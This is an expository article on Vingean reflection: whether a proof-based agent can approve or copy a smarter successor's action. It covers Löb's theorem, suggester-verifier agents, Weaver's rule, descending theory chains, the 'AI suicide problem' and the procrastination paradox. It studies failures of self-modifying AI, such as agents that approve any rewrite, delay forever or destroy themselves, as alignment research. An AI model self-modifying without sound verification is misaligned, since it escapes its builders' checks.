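# Copying a more capable successor's action without checking it: the imitation problem in Vingean reflection

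## What it means to copy a successor's choice without checking it

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent that is smarter than the reasoner. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who stressed how hard it would be for people to predict machines smarter than themselves. Around 2014, much of the work on it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety. The usual example is a program that rewrites itself or builds a better program to replace it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave the practical motive in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. People may never specify a superintelligent system directly, but may instead build a generally intelligent system that goes on to create or become one. The reliability of the final system then depends on how well the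 first one reasoned about its successor.

An agent in that position can take a shortcut by doing whatever the smarter agent does, simply because the smarter agent does it. The following six cases concern when, if ever, this is reasonable.

Call the agent that must decide now A, and the more capable agent B. B may be something A has built, something A is about to become, or just something A can observe. An observation o comes in, and B returns the action a. A has seen both o and a, and cannot reconstruct why B chose it. A can now do one of these things:

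- Check a. A establishes, by its own standards, that this particular action is good enough in this particular situation.
- Examine B's design. A sets a aside and argues, from how B works, that whatever B picks will be good.
- Copy a. A takes the action because B picked it, and establishes nothing.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a formal model of checking. Its agent contains a "suggester", a clever component that the agent does not fully trust, and has a fallback action f(o) for each observation o. The suggester proposes an action a together with a formal proof that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), where EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a. If the proof is faulty, or the suggester returns none, the agent takes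 the fallback, which can simply be doing nothing. Checking a proof takes far less insight than finding one, so A can check a great deal that it could never have discovered, provided it is given the proof. In the situation above, B has given A only an action, so A would have to find the proof alone, which is the work it hoped B would do.

The literature has no standard statement of this difficulty, and none called "the imitation problem". In the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how to ensure that an initial agent's reasoning about its future versions is reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff approached the difficulty through "tiling" agents, which, according to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, approve "the construction of highly similar agents", so that the design repeats like a tile. Others discuss trust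 in successors, or the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a proof-based agent can conclude from another agent's proofs. MIRI's circle did use the phrase "imitation problem" for a narrower puzzle in which neither agent is smarter than the other. An agent watches an exact copy of itself settle a hard decision unaided and would like to avoid doing the computation itself.

### The Vingean principle

Soares and Fallenstein argue by contradiction that A can't judge a smarter B by working out everything B will do. If A could determine B's action in every scenario, A would already know everything B would do, and B would not be smarter than A in any way. So an agent that reasons about a smarter one has to do so abstractly, without computing all of its actions beforehand. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, and Vingean reflection is reasoning that respects it.

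Under this argument, A can still predict some of B's actions. For example, a weak chess player knows that a grandmaster will recapture the queen. If A has B's source code, it could also in principle trace the program step by step, but it doesn't have time to do so before it must act. The argument therefore holds only if "smarter" includes "faster". Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, accordingly gives a weaker version, in which an agent must usually approve another agent's design without knowing that agent's exact choices.

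The same entry gives the best-known illustration. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. They knew how the program searched the tree of possible continuations, which gave them a well-founded belief that it would look effectively for winning moves. They examined the design and did not have to certify individual moves.

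Verification gets harder as the designed agent gets more freedom. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, whose obedience to fixed rules of engagement engineers might verify with present methods, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. The general will come up with strategies that nobody listed in advance, so a verifier cannot check them one by one. Arbital points out that even a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute is in A's position with respect to its own next minute. It should continue only if it expects the further thinking to be aimed at winning, but it cannot know the content of that thinking in advance.

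Backward induction, the standard method of solving a game from its last move to its first, requires A to evaluate B by computing B's choice at every point, which the Vingean principle forbids. In the abstract that MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares raise the same objection to expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, and give it as their reason for turning to agents that reason by formal proof.

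In that formal work the principle becomes a rule of grammar: A should talk about its successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers", as Arbital puts it. A quantifier is a phrase like "for every" or "there is". Compare two statements that A might try to prove about B:

- On observation o₁ B plays the knight, and playing the knight on o₁ is at least as good as the fallback.
- For every observation o, EU(o, B(o)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

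To make the knight statement, A must have predicted B's choice. In the general statement, B(o) means "whatever B returns on o", and A never has to calculate it. Similarly, we can prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n without multiplying anything out, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Fallenstein and Soares accordingly assume that the agent has a definition of the expected-utility function to reason with, but not that it ever computes the function's value for a particular observation and action.

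The general statement would also justify copying. Suppose A has proved it, and then sees B return a on observation o. Substituting a for B(o) gives EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). Checking a would have established the same inequality, but here A only has to observe B's output. An onlooker could not tell this A from one that copies blindly, since both do a because B did. The difference is that this A has a general argument about B that covers the case. Much of the formal work is about how hard such an argument is to get when B reasons in the same way as A, or better.

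### Copying an action that A could not predict

A can imitate an action it could not have predicted, because it copies the action after B has chosen it. People watching Deep Blue play couldn't predict its moves, but they could read each one off the board a moment later. The Vingean principle applies earlier, when A decides whether to build or run B. Once B has produced its output, A knows what the action is but still doesn't know the reason for it.

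B's output can reach A in several ways. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post by Benja Fallenstein, an AI comes across an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. The AI establishes that the prover uses the same system of reasoning as itself, then sees on the prover's display a lemma that would be very useful for its own work. The prover has evidently proved the lemma, but the AI has not seen the proof. The question is whether the AI may use the lemma anyway.

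A stored record raises the same question, even when the record is A's own. A reader of that post imagined a program that proves X, writes "a proof of X exists" to the hard drive, and finds the entry after a restart, and asked whether this still counts as the program's own reasoning. Another participant added that somebody could just as well have planted "2 + 2 = 5 is true" in the program's memory before switching it on, and the program might not be able to tell the two kinds of entry apart. B may also offer its choice as advice, as the suggester does, but without a proof.

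Copying also differs from delegating. An agent delegates when it lets B act with B's own abilities, and copies when it performs B's action itself and then has to handle what follows. The two can look the same for a single action. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, a member of IBM's team moved the pieces as the machine directed. This was delegation, because Deep Blue would choose the later moves too. A spectator who played one of Deep Blue's moves from the same position at home, and then tried to finish the game without the machine, would be copying.

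When A delegates to B, it has to trust B in every situation B may meet, including those A never thought of. If A instead copies one of B's actions, it keeps control of the next decision but has to make it without B's skill.

### What copying takes for granted

If A copies B's action without any supporting argument, A is assuming that B's reasoning is sound, that B's goals match A's, and that an action good for B is also good for A. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the other two are true.

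Sound reasoning here means that B's conclusions are correct. Any action B proves safe is safe, and its probability estimates are good. Deep Blue's programmers needed only a loose version of this, since a search can be effective without being perfect. An agent that acts on proofs needs the strict version, which causes the logical difficulty.

B can reason flawlessly and still pursue a different goal from the agent copying it. In the variant called losing chess, the player who gets rid of all their pieces wins. A superb program for losing chess would be an excellent B if soundness were the only standard, but copying its moves in an ordinary game would be ruinous.

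The easiest assumption to overlook is that what is good for B is good for A. A grandmaster's sacrifice is a good move for someone who can find the continuation, but anyone else may just lose a piece. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal model, an action includes both the outward act, such as a command to a robot's arm, and the agent's internal state afterwards. A may therefore be unable to perform B's action at all. It can copy the outward act, but it will then be in its own internal state, with its own abilities. Even where B's choice maximises utility for B, and A wants the same outcomes, the outward act has a different expected utility when A performs it.

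The later cases test different assumptions. Soundness is at issue for the proof-checking agent that accepts a successor's verdict, the agents that each leave a button to the next version, and the small programs that approve their own successors. The agent that adopts a better-informed agent's choice under uncertainty needs a probabilistic counterpart of soundness, as well as matching goals. The expected-utility agent that leaves a later choice open needs its earlier and later selves to have matching goals. When A copies B without having B's knowledge or abilities, the main issue is whether B's action suits A at all.

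### Proof, truth and two theorems

Several of the cases use formal proof as their model of careful reasoning, and they involve only a little logic. In a 2015 MIRI abstract, Fallenstein and Soares say that real agents are unlikely to run on proofs alone, but they defend proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. They add in their agenda that engineers already use formal methods when they want extreme reliability, as with autopilot software.

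A formal theory is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. PA represents 1 as S(0) and 2 as S(S(0)), where S means "plus one", and it has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). From these, S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)), so PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2. A program can verify each step. ZFC, the usual formal theory of sets, is much stronger than PA.

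A statement P is provable in a theory if some finite derivation ends in P. Derivations are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers, so a theory of numbers can express the claim "some number encodes a proof of P". Logicians abbreviate this claim as □P, and it is a different statement from P. For example, when P is "1 + 1 = 2", the derivation above establishes P, while an AI that only sees "1 + 1 = 2" on a prover's display, and knows how the prover works, has established only □P.

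People move from one to the other without noticing because they assume the theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. PA with the extra axiom "0 = 1", for example, is unsound because it proves a falsehood. The soundness schema for a theory T consists of the statement □P → P for every P: if T proves P, then P. This schema would let an AI go from the display to the lemma.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory, meaning one that proves no contradiction, cannot prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. For example, PA cannot prove the statement "PA does not prove 0 = 1". ZFC can prove that statement, but not the corresponding one about ZFC. It follows that a consistent theory can be unsound, meaning that it proves something false. Adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA produces such a theory,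 which is consistent because PA cannot refute the axiom.

Löb's theorem is stronger and matters more for copying. If such a theory T proves □P → P for some statement P, then T proves P. The discussion of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses the sentence "3 × 5 = 35" as an example. One would like a theory to prove the conditional "if 3 × 5 = 35 is provable, then 3 × 5 = 35", which is true of any sound theory because the sentence is not provable there. But by Löb's theorem, a theory that proved the conditional would also prove that 3 × 5 = 35.

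The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and let T* be T with "not P" added as an axiom. T* proves "P is not provable in T", by the contrapositive of □P → P. If P is not provable in T, then adding "not P" to T produces no contradiction, and T* can prove this implication. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. Therefore T together with "not P" yields a contradiction, so T proves P.

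This means an agent reasoning in T can infer P from □P only when T already proves P. It therefore cannot have a general rule for accepting whatever B might display. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem by substituting "0 = 1" for P in the soundness schema. The resulting instance amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so if T proves its own schema, it is inconsistent and proves everything.

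The post on naturalistic trust uses a parable to argue that Löb's theorem guards against a real mistake and is not just a technical nuisance. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem that she got from her thesis advisor. She has checked that her advisor uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and states only what the advisor has proved. The advisor got the theorem from her own advisor on the same terms, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone has carefully checked the person before them, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. If each of them could go from "my advisor has a proof" to "it is true", and count that as a proof, the chain could support any statement, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein concludes that an acceptable rule of trust may let A rely on others who relied on others, but only through finitely many links, ending with someone who did the work. The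 procrastination paradox, in which every version of an agent leaves a task to the next, is a similar failure running forward in time.

Fallenstein grants that the actual world is probably finite, and so probably has no infinite chains of advisors, but replies that PA and ZFC can be used to reason about infinite chains. A faulty rule of trust could therefore still turn the parable into a formal contradiction. Commenters on the post raised the more practical objection that real provers make errors. They argued that a sensible agent would give an imported result less than full confidence, lower that confidence as the chain lengthens, and have someone demand the proof when enough depends on it. MIRI's side conceded in reply that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, and that doing so might make these problems disappear. Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful in the agenda, reporting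 that many of the same obstacles carry over to early attempts at probabilistic logic.

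## A proof-checking agent that accepts a successor's verdict

The suggester-verifier agent of Fallenstein and Soares acts on a suggestion only after checking a proof, so in ordinary use it never copies an action without checking it. The difficulty begins when it considers turning itself into another agent that works the same way.

In this model, the agent makes one observation o and takes one action, each from a finite list. It represents the world only through the function EU, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The agent takes a suggested action a instead of the fallback f(o) only if its verifier accepts a proof, in some theory T such as ZFC, that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). This inequality is the "target theorem".

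Suppose a robot detects gas in a chemical plant. Its fallback is to sound the alarm, which is worth 0.6. Closing a valve would be worth 0.8 and lighting a burner 0.1. If the suggester proposes the valve and attaches a valid proof, the robot closes the valve. If the suggester proposes the burner, it cannot attach a valid proof, because a theory that proves only truths cannot prove that 0.1 is at least 0.6. The verifier then rejects the suggestion and the robot sounds the alarm.

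The general argument for safety has the same two cases. The agent takes either the fallback or an action that T proves to be at least as good, so if T is sound, the agent never does worse than f(o). This holds even if the suggester is incompetent or was built to do harm. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback of doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world, and a good suggester makes benefit likely.

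The guarantee covers only EU as defined. If that definition misdescribes the world, the agent will check proofs of true theorems about the wrong function. The guarantee also depends on the soundness of T. The agent's builders believe that T's theorems are true, but the agent never has to consider this because it only runs the checker.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same division of labour to real self-modifying software. An untrusted proposer, such as a large language model, offers a change together with evidence for it, and a small trusted "gate" admits or refuses the change. In one demonstration, the change is to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the evidence is a formal proof that the change leaves existing results alone. The gate admitted a rule under which a number placed before other numbers multiplies them, so that (2 3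 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refused a rule that would have doubled every numerical result.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* favors proof over testing a new version on sample problems because a test leaves some chance of catastrophe at every rewrite, and these chances accumulate. With an independent risk of 1 per cent per rewrite, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred rewrites is about 63 per cent. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true. The post concedes that its subject is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". One commenter doubted that the work would ever matter, since self-improving AI could take so many other forms. A defender of the paper replied that a precise model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it cannot do.

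### Building a successor of the same design

Suppose that action a replaces A with B. This counts as an ordinary action in the model, because an action includes the agent's internal state afterwards. B is also a suggester-verifier, with a fallback f′, a theory T′ and a suggester that may be far better than A's. After the switch, B receives a new observation o′ and takes the action B(o′). EU′ is the expected utility from that point on. With probability P(∗), no ordinary next step follows, for instance because somebody has damaged the machine, and this outcome has a fixed utility U∗.

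A will build B only if A has the target theorem for a. This theorem follows from three statements. P(o′) is the probability of observing o′, and Σ sums over all possible o′.

- The value of building B is the average value of what B then does: EU(o, a) = P(∗)·U∗ + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, B(o′)).
- A would lose nothing by building B even if B always took its own fallback: P(∗)·U∗ + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
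- B never does worse than its own fallback: for every o′, EU′(o′, B(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

Suppose A's fallback is worth 0.5. After the switch there is a 10 per cent chance of damage, worth 0, and a 45 per cent chance of each of two observations. B's fallback is worth 0.6 after either observation, so always taking it would yield 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.54. If B never does worse than its fallback, building B is worth at least 0.54, which is more than A's fallback. A can conclude this without knowing what B will do.

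Fallenstein and Soares assume that A can prove the statements about the value of building B and about B's fallback, since these concern the environment. Only the claim about B's performance requires A to reason about a smarter agent. It has the form that the Vingean principle demands, with B(o′) inside a "for every". The natural way to prove it is to repeat the argument that A's builders used about A:

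1. A reads B's source code. It proves that on every o′, B either takes the fallback f′(o′) or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good as the fallback.
2. Where B takes the fallback, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the inequality holds.
3. Where B takes an action with a proof, T′ proves the inequality, and therefore the inequality is true.
4. So the inequality holds for every o′, whatever B's suggester comes up with.

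When an action comes with a proof, A needs the soundness schema to infer that what was proved is true. A has to show within T that, for every o′ and every action a′, if T′ proves EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)), then that inequality is true. A can establish the rest of the argument by reading code and doing arithmetic, but not this step. A's builders took the same step when they judged A safe, but they reasoned outside T and already believed T's theorems.

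### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the obvious plan, in which B uses the same theory as A (T′ = T), fails. The plan is obvious because A has relied on T up to now, and most useful rewrites would leave most of the design alone. They developed the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The draft that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced in 2013 calls the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

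One response is to give T the missing axioms. Logicians can write down a theory that contains both ZFC and its own soundness schema, because a list of axioms can refer to itself, much as a program can print its own code. But any such theory is inconsistent because it proves its own soundness schema.

A might then ask for less. It has no need to trust B's proofs about everything, only B's proofs of target theorems. Löb's theorem defeats this too, since T can prove "if P is provable, then P" only where it already proves P. Let P be the statement that a′ is at least as good as B's fallback on o′. If T has the schema for these statements, then T proves, for every observation o′ and every action a′, that

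EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

The result no longer depends on B's suggester or B's proofs. Every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the new fallback is, as Fallenstein and Soares put it, "the worst of all possible policies". If the successor of the chemical plant robot also had sounding the alarm as its fallback, T would prove that lighting the burner is at least as good as sounding the alarm.

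In practice, B's suggester can use the absurd theorem to produce a valid proof for any action, and B's verifier, working perfectly, will accept it. A wanted to trust B because B checks its actions, but the axiom that would let A do so makes those checks worthless. In the odd case where the theorem is true, the fallback would offer no protection anyway, since no action could be worse than the fallback.

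The other response is to leave T and T′ as plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. ZFC does not contain the schema for itself, so A cannot justify the "therefore" in its argument. Without the target theorem, A takes its fallback, even though it has no proof that B is dangerous. It cannot approve B by this argument even if B is the same program on a faster processor.

A also cannot approve keeping its own code, because this model treats that as just another choice of successor. A 2015 post, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, describes an extreme consequence called the "AI suicide problem". Most logical agents with a strict safety requirement cannot prove that they will be safe in the future, so they prefer to destroy themselves.

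A can still check particular actions, because the obstacle concerns proofs that A has not seen. If A could work out B's action for every possible o′, and had a proof for each, it could establish the general claim case by case without the schema. But it would then have done all of B's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

The obstacle also concerns agents that act only on proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he did not show that such agents would preserve their own design. Even so, a self-improving AI may well use something like formal proof whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code, as Fallenstein and Soares expect.

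### Gödel machines

The Gödel machine is a hypothetical self-improving program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its own code once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on as before. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become (or remain) a suggester-verifier agent with the same fallback. If it considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same theory, it meets the Löbian obstacle directly.

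A robot whose fallback is to sound an alarm can compare a suggested action with a definite alternative. A Gödel machine's fallback is its own future behaviour, so it has to prove that the suggested action is strictly better than what it would otherwise go on to do. The machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that the theory is inconsistent and that its future self could "verify" anything. In that case, the suggester might happen to produce the best possible policy, with a proof that exploits the contradiction, and the machine would adopt it. No action is strictly better than following that policy. The machine therefore cannot prove either that its future self will do well or that it will do less than perfectly.

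### A lemma on a display

A has to decide whether to build B before B has proved anything. Fallenstein's December 2013 post, *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, shows that the problem remains even after B has finished and its result is visible.

Let A and the theorem prover in that post both reason in PA, and let L be the lemma on the display. A can prove □L, but to use the lemma it needs L itself. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □L → L only if it already proves L, in which case A could in principle have derived L without the display.

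Suppose an agent A sees a suggester-verifier agent B take action a on observation o, and B has the same theory, expected utilities and fallback as A. A can prove from B's code that B takes either the fallback or an action with a valid proof. Since a is not the fallback, a proof of EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)) must exist. But A's rule requires A to prove the inequality itself, and A has proved only that the inequality is provable. So A must either find the proof or take the fallback while B does something better.

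If the prover prints its proof, A can check each line itself and derive L, even if the prover is faulty or hostile. If the prover displays only its verdict, A has to rely on the prover being correct, and even complete certainty about that does not let A derive L. Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky describes this as the agent treating proofs checked inside its own head differently from proofs checked elsewhere. A could also search for the proof by going through every possible derivation in order of length. If PA is sound, the proof exists and the search will end, but it may take far longer than A has.

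The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a repair that MIRI discussed at its workshop that month. It changes the rule for acting and leaves the theory alone. Take an AI that does X only after proving safe(X), the statement that X is safe. Under Weaver's rule it may also do X after proving □safe(X), or □□safe(X), or the same with any other number of boxes. When L appears on the display, A can now reason as follows:

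1. A proves by itself that L implies safe(X). PA can confirm that this proof exists, so A also has □(L → safe(X)).
2. A knows how the prover works and sees L on the display, so it has □L.
3. Any theory that proves L, and proves that L implies safe(X), also proves safe(X). So A has □safe(X).
4. One box is now good enough for action, and A does X.

A never asserts safe(X), so it never needs the schema. Anyone who believes that PA is sound can see from outside that the rule is harmless. If PA proves □safe(X), then safe(X) is provable, and so X is safe. The same reasoning removes any finite number of boxes, one at a time. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that the rule also helps an agent that has run out of memory and keeps its theorems in a notebook. The agent has to add a box each time it reads back an entry, but the extra box does not affect what it may do.

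Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were both sceptical when they heard the suggestion. Suppose that the prover also follows Weaver's rule and displays whatever the rule lets it trust. When L appears, A can conclude only that L is provable with some number n of boxes in front of it, but Weaver's rule requires a definite number. A therefore again fails to trust a system that reasons exactly as it does. If the prover displays n next to L, A can simply add a box, and the problem goes away. A prover that read L off another machine showing 1584 would have to show at least 1585.

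Fallenstein uses the parable of the thesis advisors to argue that A is right to insist on the number. Someone who reports 1585 is at most 1585 advisors away from the person who did the proof, so members of an infinite chain in which nobody proved the theorem would have no number to report and could not pass the theorem on. An ordinary display gives A no such protection, since the prover may have copied the lemma from another prover that copied it in turn.

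*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* applies this to the "imitation problem", in which an agent wants to adopt the decision of its exact copy. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but Weaver's rule does not let it take the same action, because it cannot learn the number of boxes by watching the copy. One commenter thought the agent should refuse anyway. Suppose Omega, an infallible predictor, tells the agent that it is about to take action *a*. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, concludes that *a* must be safe, and takes it. The prediction comes true, but no one has checked *a*, which could have been any action.

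The post's author accepted the point but added that the copy must have made the decision on its own or copied it, directly or through a chain of copies, from an agent that did. Copying then looks sensible to an outsider. Still, the agent designs MIRI had considered by then could not copy the decision of an exact duplicate of themselves.

### Trusting only a weaker theory

The simplest way to complete A's argument is to give A a stronger theory than B. Fallenstein and Soares take the construction from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the schema for T₁, and so on. If A uses T₇ and B uses T₆, A's axioms include the missing step, that whatever T₆ proves is true. T₇ has no such axiom about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument, and A can prove the target theorem for building B. All these theories are consistent,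 assuming ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove one exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

B can in turn approve a successor that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀, so the argument permits seven rewrites in total. The last agent reasons in plain ZFC. It can still check suggestions about valves and alarms, but it has no axiom that would let it trust another agent that uses ZFC. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the builders would still have to fix the number in advance, and a trivial rewrite would use up a level as much as a major one. Since keeping the same code also counts as choosing a successor, A cannot use the argument to justify staying at T₇ either.

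*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states the general lesson that an agent can trust only an agent with a strictly weaker reasoning system, where trust means a formal proof that the other agent's conclusions will be true. "Weaker" describes only the theory, so B can still run a thousand times faster than A, and its suggester can find proofs that A's would never find. The weaker theory may not matter much for ordinary decisions, because few practical questions need anything near the full strength of ZFC.

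B loses some of A's ability to vouch for other reasoners. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ does not. This is awkward for a system whose job is to design better systems. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* thought the whole reason to get around Löb's theorem was to build a more powerful reasoner and set it to work on one's own task. The descending chain permits a more capable successor only if its theory is weaker than its parent's.

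The chain also limits which agents can copy from each other. If A uses T₇, it can accept a lemma without seeing the proof when the prover displaying it uses T₆. But B, which uses T₆, cannot do this with A's lemmas, and two agents that both use T₇ cannot do it with each other's. B therefore cannot rely on the theorems its predecessor left behind unless the predecessor also left the proofs. If A meets a machine whose theory is stronger than its own, the chain gives A no grounds for copying it.

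Amin's self-modifying interpreters also have levels. The rules of each gate can change only through the gate one level up, so no gate is used to check changes to itself. Amin lists the logic of this repeated self-reference as an open question. Fallenstein and Soares are not satisfied with the descending chain either. They place more hope in a sequence of theories that Fallenstein found in 2013, in which the trust covers only certain kinds of statement but an agent can rewrite itself indefinitely.

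## A button that every version leaves to the next

A proof-checking agent cannot trust a successor that uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares use a short story to show what can go wrong if the agent is given that trust as an extra axiom. They call the result the procrastination paradox, after someone who always plans to do some piece of work later.

An agent A wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. A is willing to wait, but only if it has a valid argument that a later version of itself will press the button. Let B be the version of A one day later.

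- On Monday, A reasons that B will either press the button on Tuesday or have a valid argument that some later version will. Either way somebody presses it, so A waits.
- On Tuesday, the agent has the same code and faces the same choice. It reasons in the same way about Wednesday's version, and waits.
- On Wednesday, it reasons in the same way about Thursday's version, and waits.

Monday's version is right that Tuesday's version will either press the button or have an argument for waiting. Tuesday's version has the same argument as Monday's, shifted by one day. Every later version also waits, so no version ever presses the button.

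The reasoning is harmless if there is a deadline. If the button stops working after Wednesday, Wednesday's version cannot leave the job to anyone and presses the button, so the earlier versions were right to wait. The paradox also disappears if waiting lowers the expected value. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each night. Waiting until Tuesday is then worth at most 0.99, so A presses on Monday.

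The paradox therefore arises only in an endless future where delay has no penalty, and some readers doubt that it matters for that reason. In the discussion of the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader found it hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning fail on infinite problems. The same reader thought the best reason to care was that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal system that misses this has failed to capture some piece of human reasoning, and we would want to capture it before relying on an AI's reasoning. Another participant said that a system in which every agent in an endless line trusts the next will prove that somebody presses the button, which is false because nobody does.

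### How far this resembles copying

Each version trusts the next version's conclusion that somebody will press the button. Monday's version trusts Tuesday's because Tuesday's would not wait without a valid argument, and Tuesday's version relies on Wednesday's in the same way. No version has a reason that doesn't depend on the next version's. The chain of thesis advisors who all cite a theorem that nobody proved has the same fault.

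But here the later self, B, is the same program a day later with no new information, so it is no smarter than A. A is also delegating the pressing to B, not copying B's action. B has not acted yet when A decides, and A would wait even if it were sure that B would press. The button case shares only the unsupported verdict with blind copying, and that is enough to cause the failure without any difference in ability.

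A comment on *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* proposes a requirement that would rule out both. For every decision, some particular version of the agent must have done the verification itself "rather than passing the buck".

### The formal version

Fallenstein and Soares put the story into their suggester-verifier model, in which an agent departs from its fallback action only on a proof that the alternative is at least as good. There is only one possible observation, ô. The actions are 1, pressing, and 0, waiting, and the fallback is to press. The expected utilities are

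EU(ô, 1) = 1 and EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, B(ô)).

So pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the later self obtains. To wait, A needs a proof that EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1), which means that waiting is worth at least 1. If A's theory T contains its own soundness schema, A can construct the proof as follows:

1. B's code shows that B either presses or waits on a valid proof, in T, that waiting is worth at least 1.
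2. If B presses, it obtains 1, so waiting is worth 1 to A.
3. If B waits, T proves that waiting is worth at least 1. By the soundness schema, this is true.
4. So waiting is worth at least 1 whatever B does.

The verifier accepts this proof, so A waits. B then receives the same proof and waits too. If B waits, the definition of the value of waiting becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which is true whatever the value is. The definition is therefore consistent with waiting being worth 1, even though an agent that wants the button pressed gets nothing from waiting forever.

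Any theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, so T could also prove that waiting is fine by deriving a contradiction, but the proof above doesn't use one. A careful designer might take each of its steps when reasoning about a trusted successor, which is why Fallenstein and Soares think the problem goes beyond formal proof. The informal argument applies however the agent works, as long as the agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough.

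### Why an agent without the schema presses

Suppose both versions now use ZFC, which has no soundness schema for itself. The argument fails at the third step, because A can no longer infer that waiting is worth at least 1 from the fact that ZFC proves it. Without a proof, A takes its fallback and presses the button. The same Löbian obstacle that prevents A from approving harmless rewrites keeps it from putting off the task forever here. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

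No proof, however clever, could make the agent wait if ZFC proves only truths and the agent's utility function correctly records whether anyone presses. Suppose the agent waited on Monday. It would have a proof that a later version presses, so a later version would press. But every later version is the same program in the same situation, so it would wait too, which is a contradiction. The agent must therefore press on Monday. This result depends on pressing being the default when the agent finds no proof. If the builders had made waiting the default, an agent without a proof would have left the button alone.

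Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, describe two opposite failures between which a theory of Vingean reflection has to find a way:

- Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant list this as the Löbian obstacle. A consistent agent has to give up that trust.
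- Agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent, but they are unsound and put tasks off forever. This is the procrastination paradox.

An agent can fail in the second way without contradicting itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of consistent theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves the soundness of the next and none proves its own. But Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no such sequence can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. Yudkowsky wrote up their result as the "Procrastination Theorem" after a MIRI workshop in December 2013.

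The button example shows why. Let version n of the agent use Tₙ, and let it wait exactly when Tₙ proves that a later version will press. T₀ proves that version 1 either presses or has a proof in T₁ that a later version will. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, it proves that some version after 0 will press, and so version 0 waits. The same argument applies to every other version, so they all wait, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

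These theories have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which all the axioms hold, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. In such a model, "somebody presses the button at step n" can be true for an n that you would never reach by counting.

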